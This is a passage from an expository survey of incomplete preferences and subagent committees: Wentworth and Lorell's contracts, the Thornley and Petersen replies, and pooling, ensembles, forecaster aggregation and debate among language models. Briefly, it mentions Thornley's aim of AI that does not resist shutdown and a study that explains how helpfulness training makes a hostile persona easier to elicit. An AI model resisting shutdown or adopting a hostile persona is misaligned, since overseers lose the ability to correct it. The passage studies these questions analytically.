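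A committee behaves this way if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each has a veto. As with Ann and Bob's joint fund, nobody can exploit the committee, because each member vetoes any trade that would make them worse off.

Wentworth also argued the converse. If an agent's preferences over finitely many options contain no cycles, the options can be placed in a space so that the agent prefers option A to option B exactly when A is higher in every dimension. Each dimension is then one committee member's utility scale. The smallest number of dimensions that works is called the order dimension, which is 1 for a complete ranking and 2 for the pizza committee.

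Markets were an important example for Wentworth, because whether a market accepts a trade depends on who owns what. In Nate Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), someone offers 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms to a market of two people, Alice and Bob. The market accepts if the decision is up to Alice, but Bob refuses if he owns nearly everything. The distribution of wealth is a hidden state that makes the market's preferences depend on its history.

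The 2019 post left out uncertainty. Wentworth conjectured that a committee of Bayesian agents could represent such systems when probabilities are included, and called this a wide-open problem. For example, such a committee can represent the preferences Dick and Jane share, using their two probability–utility pairs.

### Giving up vetoes by contract

Soares later convinced Wentworth that the committee does waste something. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argued that the committee's members would sign contracts that fill the gaps in its preferences. They took up the question because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

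Their example is a pizza that John and David share:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

David and John both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David ranks anchovy above both and John ranks it below both. Their committee therefore has no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings. No utility function fits these preferences. If "no preference" meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, so those two would have equal utility, even though the committee prefers pepperoni.

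John and David get three offers to swap their current pizza for a random one. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. So they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Under a contract, they each give up that veto. The committee then ranks sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

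Whether both gain depends on how often each move comes up. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let the contract be random. When the two sign, a lottery decides whether each man's waiver takes effect, with chances that leave the probability of anchovy unchanged. Suppose that they start with cheese and that each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. The final pizza is then:

| | Both keep their vetoes | Both waive | John waives, David waives with probability 7/9 |
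|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 29.6% | 28.0% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| David's expected utility | 3.024 | 3.056 | 3.072 |
| John's expected utility | 3.024 | 3.104 | 3.072 |

The only change in the last column is that 4.8 percentage points move from mushroom to pepperoni. Both men gain from this, however strongly they feel about each topping. If David's waiver doesn't take effect, the committee still can't rank anchovy against pepperoni, but it now prefers both to mushroom, so a utility function can assign anchovy and pepperoni the same value.

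The same trick should work whenever a committee prefers B to A and can't rank C against either. Allowing moves from A to C more often makes C more likely, and allowing moves from C to B more often makes C less likely, so the committee can set the two chances to keep C's probability the same while shifting probability from A to B. Wentworth and Lorell also showed that preferences without any such trio can be represented by a utility function. They concluded that such incomplete preferences are unstable, because the members always have a reason to complete them. They described the argument as an intuitive sketch, not a rigorous proof.

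The members still have to bargain over the terms. If John always waives, he gains as long as David's probability of waiving is above 4/9, while David gains at any probability and wants it as low as possible. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the gaps could remain if bargaining breaks down. They also tease economists who say that real markets don't behave like a single utility maximiser, pointing out that if this is true, someone could earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts.

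### When the members expect different offers

The argument assumes that David and John have the same beliefs about future offers. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this and say that if their beliefs differed, there might be no randomised contract that both want. They say bets or insurance might then help, but they don't work out how.

To see when a contract exists, suppose the two share a pizza every evening for a season and get one offer per evening, so that no trade leads on to another. Let *a* be the expected number of chances to move from mushroom to anchovy, and *b* the expected number of chances to move from anchovy to pepperoni. John waives his veto with probability *x* and David waives his with probability *y*. A move from mushroom to anchovy gives David 2 and costs John 1. A move from anchovy to pepperoni gives John 2 and costs David 1. Their expected gains are

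David: 2*xa* − *yb*  John: 2*yb* − *xa*.

So David wants *y*/*x* to be below 2 divided by *b*/*a*, and John wants it to be above ½ divided by *b*/*a*. If they agree on the ratio *b*/*a*, some value of *y*/*x* always lies between these limits. If they disagree, each man's limit uses his own ratio, and both can gain only if David's ratio is less than four times John's. At exactly four times, they can both break even but cannot both gain. The factor is four because each man gains twice as much from the other's waiver as he loses from his own.

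Suppose David's ratio is 3 and John's is 0.5. David then accepts only values of *y*/*x* up to 2/3, and John accepts only values of 1 or more, so they can't make a deal. Each thinks he would have to make his own concession too often. If their ratios were swapped, each would think his own concession rare, and any *y*/*x* between 1/6 and 4 would suit both. That range is wider than it would be if both had a ratio of 3 or both had 0.5.

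A side bet can turn the bad case into a deal if David and John have something else to trade, such as coins that each values at 1. Suppose both waive every veto, John pays David a coin for each chance to move from anchovy to pepperoni, and David pays John a coin for each chance to move from mushroom to anchovy:

| | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom-to-anchovy chances | 10 | 20 |
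| Anchovy-to-pepperoni chances | 30 | 10 |
| Gain from the waivers | −10 | 0 |
| Gain from the side bet | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

This works only if both can count the offers, neither can influence them, and both pay up at the end. But David would rather bet and keep his veto, because he expects 20 from the bet alone and only 10 from the bet together with the waivers. John expects 10 either way, so he has no reason to insist on the waivers. Their disagreement gives them a reason to bet, but the bet saves the contract only if they have to accept the bet and the waivers together.

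If David and John can pay each other in coins, they don't need to agree on a forecast, because they can settle the trade once they hold a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy. If David then pays John 1.5 coins to accept the trade, each is better off by 0.5 coins.

Even without coins, they could take turns. John waives his veto first, and then need not waive it again until David has waived his. If each man's counts are right and the chances come in random order, David expects to gain about 8 and John about 6. So a contract whose terms depend on what happens can succeed where one with fixed probabilities fails. Wentworth and Lorell similarly suggest that members may need to commit to a policy instead of a fixed set of preferences. But this committee's response to an offer of anchovy depends on who waived last, so it still has no utility function over pizzas and is path-dependent in much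 the same way as the market in the 2019 post.

Beliefs can also change which pizza each member wants. If vegetarians often offer to trade sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, a mushroom pizza is worth having because it can be traded for sausage. If only David expects to meet such vegetarians, he and John will disagree about mushroom pizzas because of their beliefs rather than their tastes.

### Thornley's objection

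Thornley had argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the usual case against incomplete preferences depends on an assumption that is likely false. He objected that Wentworth and Lorell consider only a short-sighted veto rule, under which the committee compares each offer with the pizza it has now and ignores offers that may come later.

He proposed a different rule, Caprice, named after a similar rule of Brian Weatherson's for agents with several probability functions. It forbids a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by every utility function and better by at least one. The agent may choose freely among the rest. If John and David hold a mushroom pizza and know that they will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni, the rule forbids keeping the mushroom because they could end up with pepperoni, so they take the anchovy without needing a contract.

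This is more convincing for a single agent than for a committee. After the first trade, Caprice allows the pair to stay with anchovy, which John likes less than the mushroom he gave up. If they go on to pepperoni with probability *q*, John's expected utility is 1 + 2*q*, so he will agree to the first trade only if *q* is at least ½. John therefore needs a promise from David, which is again a contract.

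Wentworth replied that the members usually don't know which offers will come. Thornley answered that they can treat the first trade as a gamble. If there is a one in four chance that pepperoni is offered next, and they would accept it, the gamble is worth 1.5 to John and 2.75 to David. John prefers to keep the mushroom, David prefers to trade, and neither choice is dominated.

A committee should not infer that the gamble is better than mushroom just because pepperoni is better than mushroom and anchovy is not worse. John's numbers illustrate why, and Thornley showed that the general principle behind this inference leads to cyclic preferences. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) examine the wider question of how dominance between gambles works when an agent can't rank every outcome.

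Thornley also argued that an agent that looks ahead can avoid dominated plans without completing its preferences, while one that doesn't look ahead has no reason to complete them because it won't notice what it is missing. Wentworth and Lorell had conceded that their members look ahead when they sign contracts but not when they trade. They thought this made sense if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences beforehand.

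Even then, completing the preferences may not help. Suppose a short-sighted committee must choose between mushroom and anchovy in one of two equally likely situations. In the first, only anchovy leads to an offer of something better than mushroom, and in the second, only mushroom leads to an offer of something better than anchovy. Whatever rule the designer fixes, the committee misses an improvement half the time. If the first situation instead has probability 0.6, always choosing anchovy lowers that rate to 40 percent, but only foresight can lower it to zero.

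Another of Thornley's policies is never to choose an option worse than one the agent turned down earlier. An agent that prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has swapped pepperoni for anchovy would then refuse mushroom. Gustafsson objected that the agent has no reason to refuse, because the pepperoni is gone and mushroom is not worse than anything still available. The objection is weaker against a committee, because its members can have reasons to hold each other to an agreement that takes past options into account.

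### Petersen's theorems and Wentworth's reply

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalized the case for foresight. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now, drops any that another of these plans beat at an earlier stage, and chooses any of the rest. Petersen proved that an agent with incomplete preferences that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result covers agents that replan at every step and agents that reason backwards from the end. Under uncertainty, the result for agents that replan requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

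Another worry was trammelling, Petersen's term for repeated choices gradually closing the gaps. Petersen argued informally that this doesn't happen if the agent has considered all the choices it might face. For agents that meet choices they hadn't imagined, Petersen proved a limit on trammelling. If the options can be sorted into classes so that the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes, then at least one option per class stays freely choosable, however many choices the agent faces. With only mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy on offer, the classes are {mushroom, pepperoni} and {anchovy}, so the choice between pepperoni and anchovy stays open. The theorem doesn't cover the full menu, because everyone ranks cheese below both mushroom and anchovy, which the agent can't rank against each other.

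Wentworth answered in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the rule only moves the completion to the start. The agent picks a plan at time zero and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences. Suppose David and John choose between anchovy and pepperoni on the first evening and between anchovy and mushroom on the second. Their total utilities are:

| Plan | David | John |
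|---|---|---|
| Anchovy, then anchovy | 6 | 2 |
| Pepperoni, then anchovy | 5 | 4 |
| Pepperoni, then mushroom | 3 | 5 |
| Anchovy, then mushroom | 4 | 3 |

The committee can't rank the two pizzas on either evening, but the last plan is worse for both men than the second. So if they have anchovy on the first evening, they must also have it on the second. Wentworth would count that as a gap that has closed. On Petersen's definition the gap hasn't closed, because three plans were acceptable at the start and the agent only carried one out.

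Petersen added that choosing a plan doesn't show that the agent prefers it. Offered mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, the agent will take either pepperoni or anchovy, which looks like indifference between the two. A small bonus on one of them, like the penny in the umbrella example, would help distinguish indifference from a gap. Wentworth said his main question was whether a capable agent's behaviour would still show such gaps. A forum post from May 2026, *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, links to the theorems.

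Petersen stressed that the theorems are about one agent with gaps in its preferences, not a group of subagents, and agreed that collusion looks like the first big obstacle to building such an agent out of subagents. David and John have good reason to collude. They can do so by agreeing on weights for their expected utilities, as Critch's principals do. In the two-evening example, a weight for David above 2/3 selects the first plan, a weight between 1/3 and 2/3 selects the second, and a weight below 1/3 selects the third. Once they agree on a weight, they can compare any two plans.

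However, none of this gives the members a common forecast. Petersen's proofs assume that the agent has a single probability distribution, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that the members share one. If David and John disagree about the offers, their committee ends up with no gaps in its preferences but no single prior, like Critch's successor.

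## AI systems composed of several models or subagents

David and John could close the gaps in their preferences because each had interests of his own and both could sign a contract. Engineers also build AI systems out of parts that disagree. They average several neural networks, have language models vote or debate, and pool the models' forecasts. Most of these systems return a single answer or probability, but the parts may never have agreed on it. The systems may return only one because the training method rewards only a single distribution or because the output has room for only one answer.

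### A network as a pool of subagents

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) models a single network as a group of subagents. Each subagent *i* is represented by a probability distribution *P*ᵢ over outcomes, such as the words a language model might produce next. The subagent's utility for an outcome *o* is log *P*ᵢ(*o*), so it prefers outcomes it considers more likely. Lee and colleagues chose the logarithm because developers train most networks to give the training data a high log-probability. They also draw on active inference, a theory in which agents predict the outcomes they aim to bring about.

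In this model, subagents combine by geometric pooling. The last layer of a typical network computes one number for each outcome, called a logit. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose each logit *z* is the average of two subagents' logits, *z*₁ and *z*₂. Then

e^*z* = e^((*z*₁ + *z*₂)/2) = √(e^*z*₁ · e^*z*₂),

which is an equally weighted geometric average. If the network adds the logits without halving them, the result is still a geometric pool, but of sharper versions of the two distributions.

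A member's gain from joining is

Σ *P*(*o*) · log *P*ᵢ(*o*) − Σ *P*ᵢ(*o*) · log *P*ᵢ(*o*),

where *P* is the pool and *P*ᵢ is the member's own distribution. The first sum is the member's expected utility if outcomes occur with the pool's probabilities. The second is its expected utility if they occur with its own.

With only two outcomes, the members can't all gain. The formula simplifies to (*x* − *x*ᵢ) · log(*x*ᵢ/(1 − *x*ᵢ)), where *x* and *x*ᵢ are the pool's and the member's probabilities for one of the outcomes. A member gains only if the outcome it thinks more likely has a higher probability in the pool than the member gave it. This can't be true for every member, because the pool always lies between the members' lowest and highest probabilities. If Ann gives rain a probability of 0.3 and Bob gives it 0.9, their geometric pool is 0.66, so Ann loses about 0.31 and Bob about 0.52.

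Under linear pooling, the members can never all gain, however many outcomes there are. The weighted average of their gains equals their average entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is), minus the pool's entropy, minus the average divergence between the pool and the members. A mixture of different distributions always has more entropy than those distributions have on average, and divergences are never negative. The average gain is therefore negative, so at least one member loses. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to picking a member at random and letting that member decide.

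With three or more outcomes, geometric pooling can benefit everyone. In an example from the paper's appendix, two subagents agree on a likely outcome, and each also gives some probability to an outcome that the other almost rules out:

| | Shared outcome | First one's own | Second one's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Second subagent | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
| Linear pool | 0.899 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
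| Geometric pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

Each subagent has an expected utility of −0.33 under its own probabilities. The geometric pool raises this to −0.20, and the linear pool lowers it to −0.56. Both subagents gain from the geometric pool because each nearly vetoes the other's private outcome, which leaves more probability for the outcome they both like best.

For some groups, no choice of weights lets every member gain from pooling. Lee and colleagues prove this using members who are each almost certain of a different outcome. Suppose there are three outcomes, and each of three members assigns a probability of 0.98 to a different one and 0.01 to each of the other two. A member then gains only if the pooled distribution assigns more than 0.98 to the outcome that member thinks most likely, and no distribution can do that for two outcomes at once.

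The Pareto condition judges each option by the member's own beliefs, whereas this measure judges the pool by the pool's beliefs. Using the pool's beliefs makes sense if the outcomes are the network's own outputs. A language model that samples its next word from the pool produces words with those frequencies, so they are like the agreed chances on Dick and Jane's lottery tickets. But if the distributions are beliefs about the weather, a member could expect the gain only after adopting the pool's beliefs. The first subagent in the table expects the geometric pool's forecast to have a log score of −0.48, worse than the −0.33 it expects from its own forecast. A member expects a worse score from any pool that differs from its own distribution.

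The measure also favors certainty, since a member that assigns rain a probability of 0.51 would gain most from a pool that was sure of rain. So the theorems describe when several tendencies can reinforce each other in one network's output, not whether Bayesian agents with different priors can respect all the preferences they share.

We also can't tell from a network's output which subagents it contains. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be split into any number of distinct subagents. A subagent that gains from being pooled with others can itself have parts that lose. Lee and colleagues add that their subagents need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained model.

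They use the model to explain a reported side effect of training, in which making a language model more helpful also makes it easier to draw out a hostile persona. Suppose a developer increases the weight of a helpful subagent while keeping the overall output almost the same. To offset the change, the weight of an opposed subagent must rise or the weight of an allied one must fall. This explanation depends on the assumption that the output barely changes.

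### Ensembles that average and ensembles that keep a set

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task and run side by side. Its output is usually the average of their probabilities, which doesn't show whether the networks disagree or are all uncertain. If one network gives answer A a probability of 0.3 and another gives it 0.9, the average is 0.6, the same as if both had given it 0.6. If B is the only other answer, the ensemble chooses A in both cases.

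In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) instead keep the convex hull of the members' distributions. Their system commits to an answer only if the lowest probability any member gives it exceeds the highest probability any member gives each alternative. If two networks choosing between A and B both give A a probability of 0.6, the system commits to A, because B gets at most 0.4. If they give A probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, the system returns both answers, because A's lowest probability is 0.3 and B's highest is 0.7.

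Manchingal and colleagues built ensembles from three small open language models. The members of each ensemble were versions of one model, fine-tuned on resampled data with different settings. When the members conflicted, the user saw more than one answer. On multiple-choice questions, the ensembles gave a single answer 73 to 91 percent of the time and were right in 89 to 98 percent of those cases. The sets of answers they returned averaged 1.1 to 1.5 options and contained the correct answer on 89 to 98 percent of questions. When the researchers corrupted the text that came with a question, the share of single answers fell from 87–92 percent to 65–71 percent.

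Some disagreement is only about wording. One version may begin its answer with "Paris" and another with "The", although both name Paris. For open-ended questions, the system therefore groups answers by meaning before it compares their probabilities. At equal coverage, this made it more accurate than two established methods, by up to 19 percentage points on one set of questions and 9.5 on another. The rule has the weakness that Nau saw in unions of opinions. Adding members can only widen the intervals, so it never makes the ensemble commit more often.

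A set is not always more informative than an average with a good measure of disagreement beside it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, took the same image classifiers' predictions and summarised them in both ways. One summary gave every prediction equal weight. The other was a credal set, with an interval for each class from the lowest to the highest probability that any member gave it. Wang and colleagues then tested whether high uncertainty identified likely mistakes and images unlike the training data. For classifiers trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, the average scores over six kinds of model were as follows (higher is better):

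| Summary and measure | Spotting likely mistakes | Spotting unfamiliar house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, mutual information | 0.981 | 0.766 |
| Equal weights, Wasserstein distance | 0.982 | 0.817 |
| Credal set, entropy difference | 0.976 | 0.780 |
| Credal set, generalised Hartley measure | 0.982 | 0.830 |

The Hartley measure, which measures how much probability the credal set leaves unassigned to any single class, was best at detecting unfamiliar images. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the members are from a central distribution, was best at detecting mistakes, by tiny margins. A credal set with a poor measure did worse than equal weights with a good one. Averaging the probabilities thus loses information only if the system also discards the members' separate predictions.

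The width of an ensemble's credal set also depends on how engineers produced the members. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that members of a standard deep ensemble differ because their training started from different random numbers, and that converting their predictions into a credal set doesn't change this. Such a set may not cover every opinion the evidence allows. It may also be too narrow because, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), nominally independent members can implicitly share learned parameters when the models are large, so the ensemble behaves like far fewer models.

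### Forecasts that become one number

Forecasting systems usually average several forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the mean, trimmed mean or median of ten forecasts was much more accurate than one forecast picked at random. If the forecasts differ only because the same system answers slightly differently on each run, there is no need to preserve the disagreement.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, pooled the forecasts of different language models. They took 70 forecasters from ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world yes-or-no questions, and divided them into 16 overlapping groups that had answered the same questions. In each group they set aside the most accurate forecaster and tested whether any two weaker ones could match it together. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened.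 There were 1,121 such pairs:

| Pooling rule | Groups with a pair that matched the best forecaster | Pairs that matched it | Pairs that matched or beat both their members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, learned weights | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Linear, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds, learned weights | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Log-odds, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 61.5% |

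The log-odds rule with equal weights is the geometric pool for two outcomes. Learned weights did not have to add up to 1, so these rules could also correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low, though Peng and colleagues report that correcting individual forecasters does not generally explain the gains. The count of successful groups makes the method look better than it is, because each group needs only one good pair and the researchers used the test results to identify it. The 28.1 percent figure is a better guide to how a pair chosen without those results would perform. Larger pools helped little. With pools of three, four and five members, learned linear pooling succeeded in 12, 11 and 11 groups.

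Each of these rules returns a single number. A user who receives 0.6 can't tell whether the models' estimates were 0.6 and 0.6 or 0.3 and 0.9. The benchmark scores only the single number, so training the weights doesn't reward a rule for reporting disagreement between the models.

### Votes and debates

A majority vote also discards the margin, since seven votes to none and four to three produce the same answer. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) studies debates in which the outvoted minority was right, and trains a classifier to decide when to overturn the majority. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) reports that 81.2 percent of the majorities the classifier overturned were wrong. When a language model read the whole debate and decided instead, only 42.7 percent of the majorities it overturned were wrong, and its decisions lowered overall accuracy.

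Debate between models can remove their disagreement before their verdicts are aggregated. Shu had seven language models from seven providers judge whether 600 pieces of code were correct. The models first answered separately, then answered again in each of three rounds after seeing the other six verdicts and short excerpts of the reasoning. On the 291 pieces of code for which every model gave a readable verdict throughout, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 percent to 95.2 percent after one round and 99.3 percent after three. Accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 percent. Before the debate, the majority was wrong 24 times, and at least one model dissented in 16 of those cases. Afterwards, the majority was wrong 22 times, and no model dissented in any of them.

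Debate made the panel harder to correct. Shu replaced each of the seven models' votes in turn with the result of running the code on a fifth of its tests. Before the debate, this changed the majority in 8 of 2,037 trials, always for the better, though these trials involved only two pieces of code. After one round of debate, it never changed the majority. The sample leans towards easy cases because the models gave unreadable verdicts more often on contested code. In a smaller test on 141 mathematics problems, one round of debate raised the share of unanimous answers from 73.8 to 97.2 percent and the number of unanimous errors from one to seven.

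*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) also found little gain in accuracy from debate. In 200 debates among copies of one model, a wrong majority became right five times and a right majority became wrong six times, so the number of correct majorities fell from 152 to 151.

But debate doesn't always produce consensus. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) reports that a standard debate raised the share of questions without a majority answer from 0.4 to 15.2 percent on one set of questions and from 5.6 to 14.2 percent on another. When each agent had to name a ground for its claims, the share was 0.4 percent on both sets. The format of a debate can evidently make a majority answer more or less likely.

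### Where the pressure to agree comes from

Shu also tested how much of the models' convergence came from contact between them. On 280 pieces of code, the models answered a second time under four different conditions:

| What the models received before answering again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (first, separate answers) | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% |
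| The others' real verdicts without reasons | about 90% |
| The others' real verdicts with reasons | about 94% |

About four fifths of the rise happened without any contact between the models. Seeing the other models' verdicts mainly affected which way a model changed its answer. Even when the verdicts shown were random, about nine in ten changes went towards the majority. Adding the models' reasons raised unanimity by only 4.3 points, although the excerpts were too short to test long arguments fairly.

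Agreement of this kind is closer to DeGroot's repeated averaging than to agreement among Aumann's Bayesians, who learn from each other's evidence. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models each agent as keeping a count for each possible answer and adding its neighbours' answers to those counts by Bayes' rule. In this model, the agents' average accuracy may rise or fall in a given debate, but its expected value stays the same from round to round.

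In other systems, the designer imposes a single answer. An ensemble averages its networks' outputs because its designer chose that rule, and a softmax layer returns one distribution however much the parts of a network conflict. *ARLArena* (2026) describes a debate protocol that stops when more than half the agents agree. If they still disagree at the last round, the system picks one of their answers at random. If every agent's answer has the same chance, this is the random dictator rule, and over many runs the system's answers follow the linear pool. The disagreement makes the answers vary between runs, but no one can detect it from a single answer. Manchingal and colleagues' system has the same kind of conflict but returns a set, because its designers allowed that output.

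None of these experiments tests the pressure that Wentworth and Lorell described, where the members themselves gain by filling the gaps in their preferences. The seven judges had no stake in the verdict and nothing to trade, and the networks in an ensemble never interact. A test would need parts with different goals that can make binding agreements and can expect different results from those agreements.

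## Do copies of one AI model share a prior?

Shu's seven judges came from seven providers, but companies also run many copies of a single language model at once. These copies have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and differ only in the text each has read. They look like the agents in Aumann's theorem, which share a prior but have different information. If they are, the priors in a team of copies don't conflict, and the team has at most different goals to combine.

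### What a model's prior could be

Given any text, a model's weights determine a probability for each possible next word. Multiplying these probabilities word by word gives a probability for every complete text. In this sense a model always has a sharp prior, and reading a prompt is exact conditioning. But the prior is over texts, so the probability that the next words are "rain is likely" isn't the probability of rain.

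One could instead look at the probabilities a model gives when a question includes no evidence. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models often start with biased expectations about coins but update in a broadly Bayesian way once the prompt contains enough flips. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a less direct method, which uses GPT-4's response at each step as the data for the next. The responses should eventually be samples from the model's prior, but only if the model already follows Bayes' rule when it learns from its prompt.

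Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further, complicates both meanings. One base model can have many fine-tuned versions with different tendencies, so copies of one version may share a prior that other versions don't.

Aumann's theorem requires one distribution *P* over events in the world such that a copy gives an event *X* the probability *P*(*X* | *e*) after reading evidence *e*. Copies with identical weights compute the same function, so they share a prior if that function has this form.

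### Copies with different evidence

Suppose one copy has read the barometer and another has seen the sky. If their function has the right form, they should reach agreement by talking, as Aaronson's Ann and Bob did. They can also put both observations into one prompt. The same training produced both copies' priors, so neither copy can claim that its own prior has a better origin, a claim that Hanson's theorem would require if the priors differed.

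Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, ran a similar experiment with three copies of GPT-5.4 mini and 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. All three copies read half of the documents about a question, and the researchers divided the rest among them. At first, the copies' forecasts varied 1.7 times as much as when all three had read everything. After one exchange of forecasts and reasons, the variance fell by 73 percent. The accuracy of the pooled forecast depended on what the copies exchanged:

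| What the copies exchanged | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.206 |
| Forecasts only, once | 0.211 |
| Forecasts and reasons, once | 0.178 |
| Forecasts and reasons, twice | 0.196 |

Ideal Bayesians with a common prior would not expect hearing each other's forecasts, or talking for another round, to make them less accurate. In Aaronson's example, Bob could infer from Ann's 5/6 that the barometer was falling, whereas Li and colleagues argue that forecasters can't share private evidence through numbers alone. These copies seem to have got nothing useful from the numbers, although the difference between 0.206 and 0.211 is small enough to be chance.

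### Does a model treat its prompt as evidence?

Two copies that pool their evidence may still read it in different orders, which can change a language model's final opinion but not a Bayesian's. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports that a model made different predictions after reading the same observations in different orders, while a standard statistical method always reached the same result.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement, the martingale property. They showed models 50 coin tosses and had each model generate more, which it then read as if they were data. The model's predictions should stay the same on average, because tosses it made up contain no new information about the coin. Most models passed when they generated 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more models' predictions drifted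 when they generated 100. In a similar test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such violations occur but argue that they can make predictions only slightly worse. When two Qwen2.5 models predicted the next symbol after reading 256 random ones, their expected logarithmic loss was only 0.011 to 0.039 bits higher than an ideal Bayesian's, after a small adjustment that kept every probability above zero. Chlon and colleagues also proved that averaging a model's predictions over different orders of the same evidence gives an expected loss no higher than using one order picked at random. That average is a linear pool of copies that disagree only because they read the evidence in different orders.

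Newer models can apply Bayes' rule well if they reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models a prior over eight invented classes of protein, along with the probabilities of every experimental result. Models that answered without reasoning ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian did. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results until the researchers let it run code, then matched the ideal.

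In that experiment, however, the researchers supplied the prior. When nobody supplies one, two copies can both calculate perfectly and still disagree if they start from different priors.

### Separate conversations with one model

Researchers have tested whether separate conversations start from the same probabilities by asking a model related questions in different chats. If the answers all come from one distribution, together they must obey the rules of probability. Filbry and colleagues asked three models about future events, such as whether a film would get a rating of 95 percent or higher. For almost every combination of model and rule, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios when each question had its own chat. Gemma's answers broke a rule in only one of 30 scenarios when it got the questions in a single chat.

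Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models know the rules but have no lasting representation shared across conversations. If so, each conversation may settle on its own coherent distribution, depending on what came up first. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that question order changed the probabilities reported by models but not those reported by people.

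*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured such conflicts by the profit an outsider could make from them. In one example, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjacent ranges of a stock's return in separate sessions, but 0.8167 to the combined range. Someone who bought tickets on the two parts and sold one on the whole would gain about 0.033 whatever happened, as the outsider did with Ann and Bob's joint fund. Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.002 to 0.2 per unit staked. For the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, asking all 14 questions in one prompt removed nearly all of this profit.

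The conflicts can be much smaller if the prompt contains the relevant evidence. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models short records, such as a news source's past accuracy. In separate calls, each model estimated how likely a claim was to be true, how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was if the source was careful and if it was careless. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct estimates for the claims differed from those implied by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. GLM 5.3's conflicts mostly depended on how the question was worded, but some of Gemini 3.8 Flash's persisted in every wording. So separate copies of the best models come close to sharing a prior on questions like these. The evidence that copies share a prior is weaker for forecasts that depend on a model's background views, though Filbry and colleagues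 tested older models on those.

### Sampling, prompts and personas

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even copies with identical prompts can answer differently. This randomness seems to have little effect on the probabilities they state. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times on 95 percent of the questions. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost the same likelihoods in all 30 samples for each item tested.

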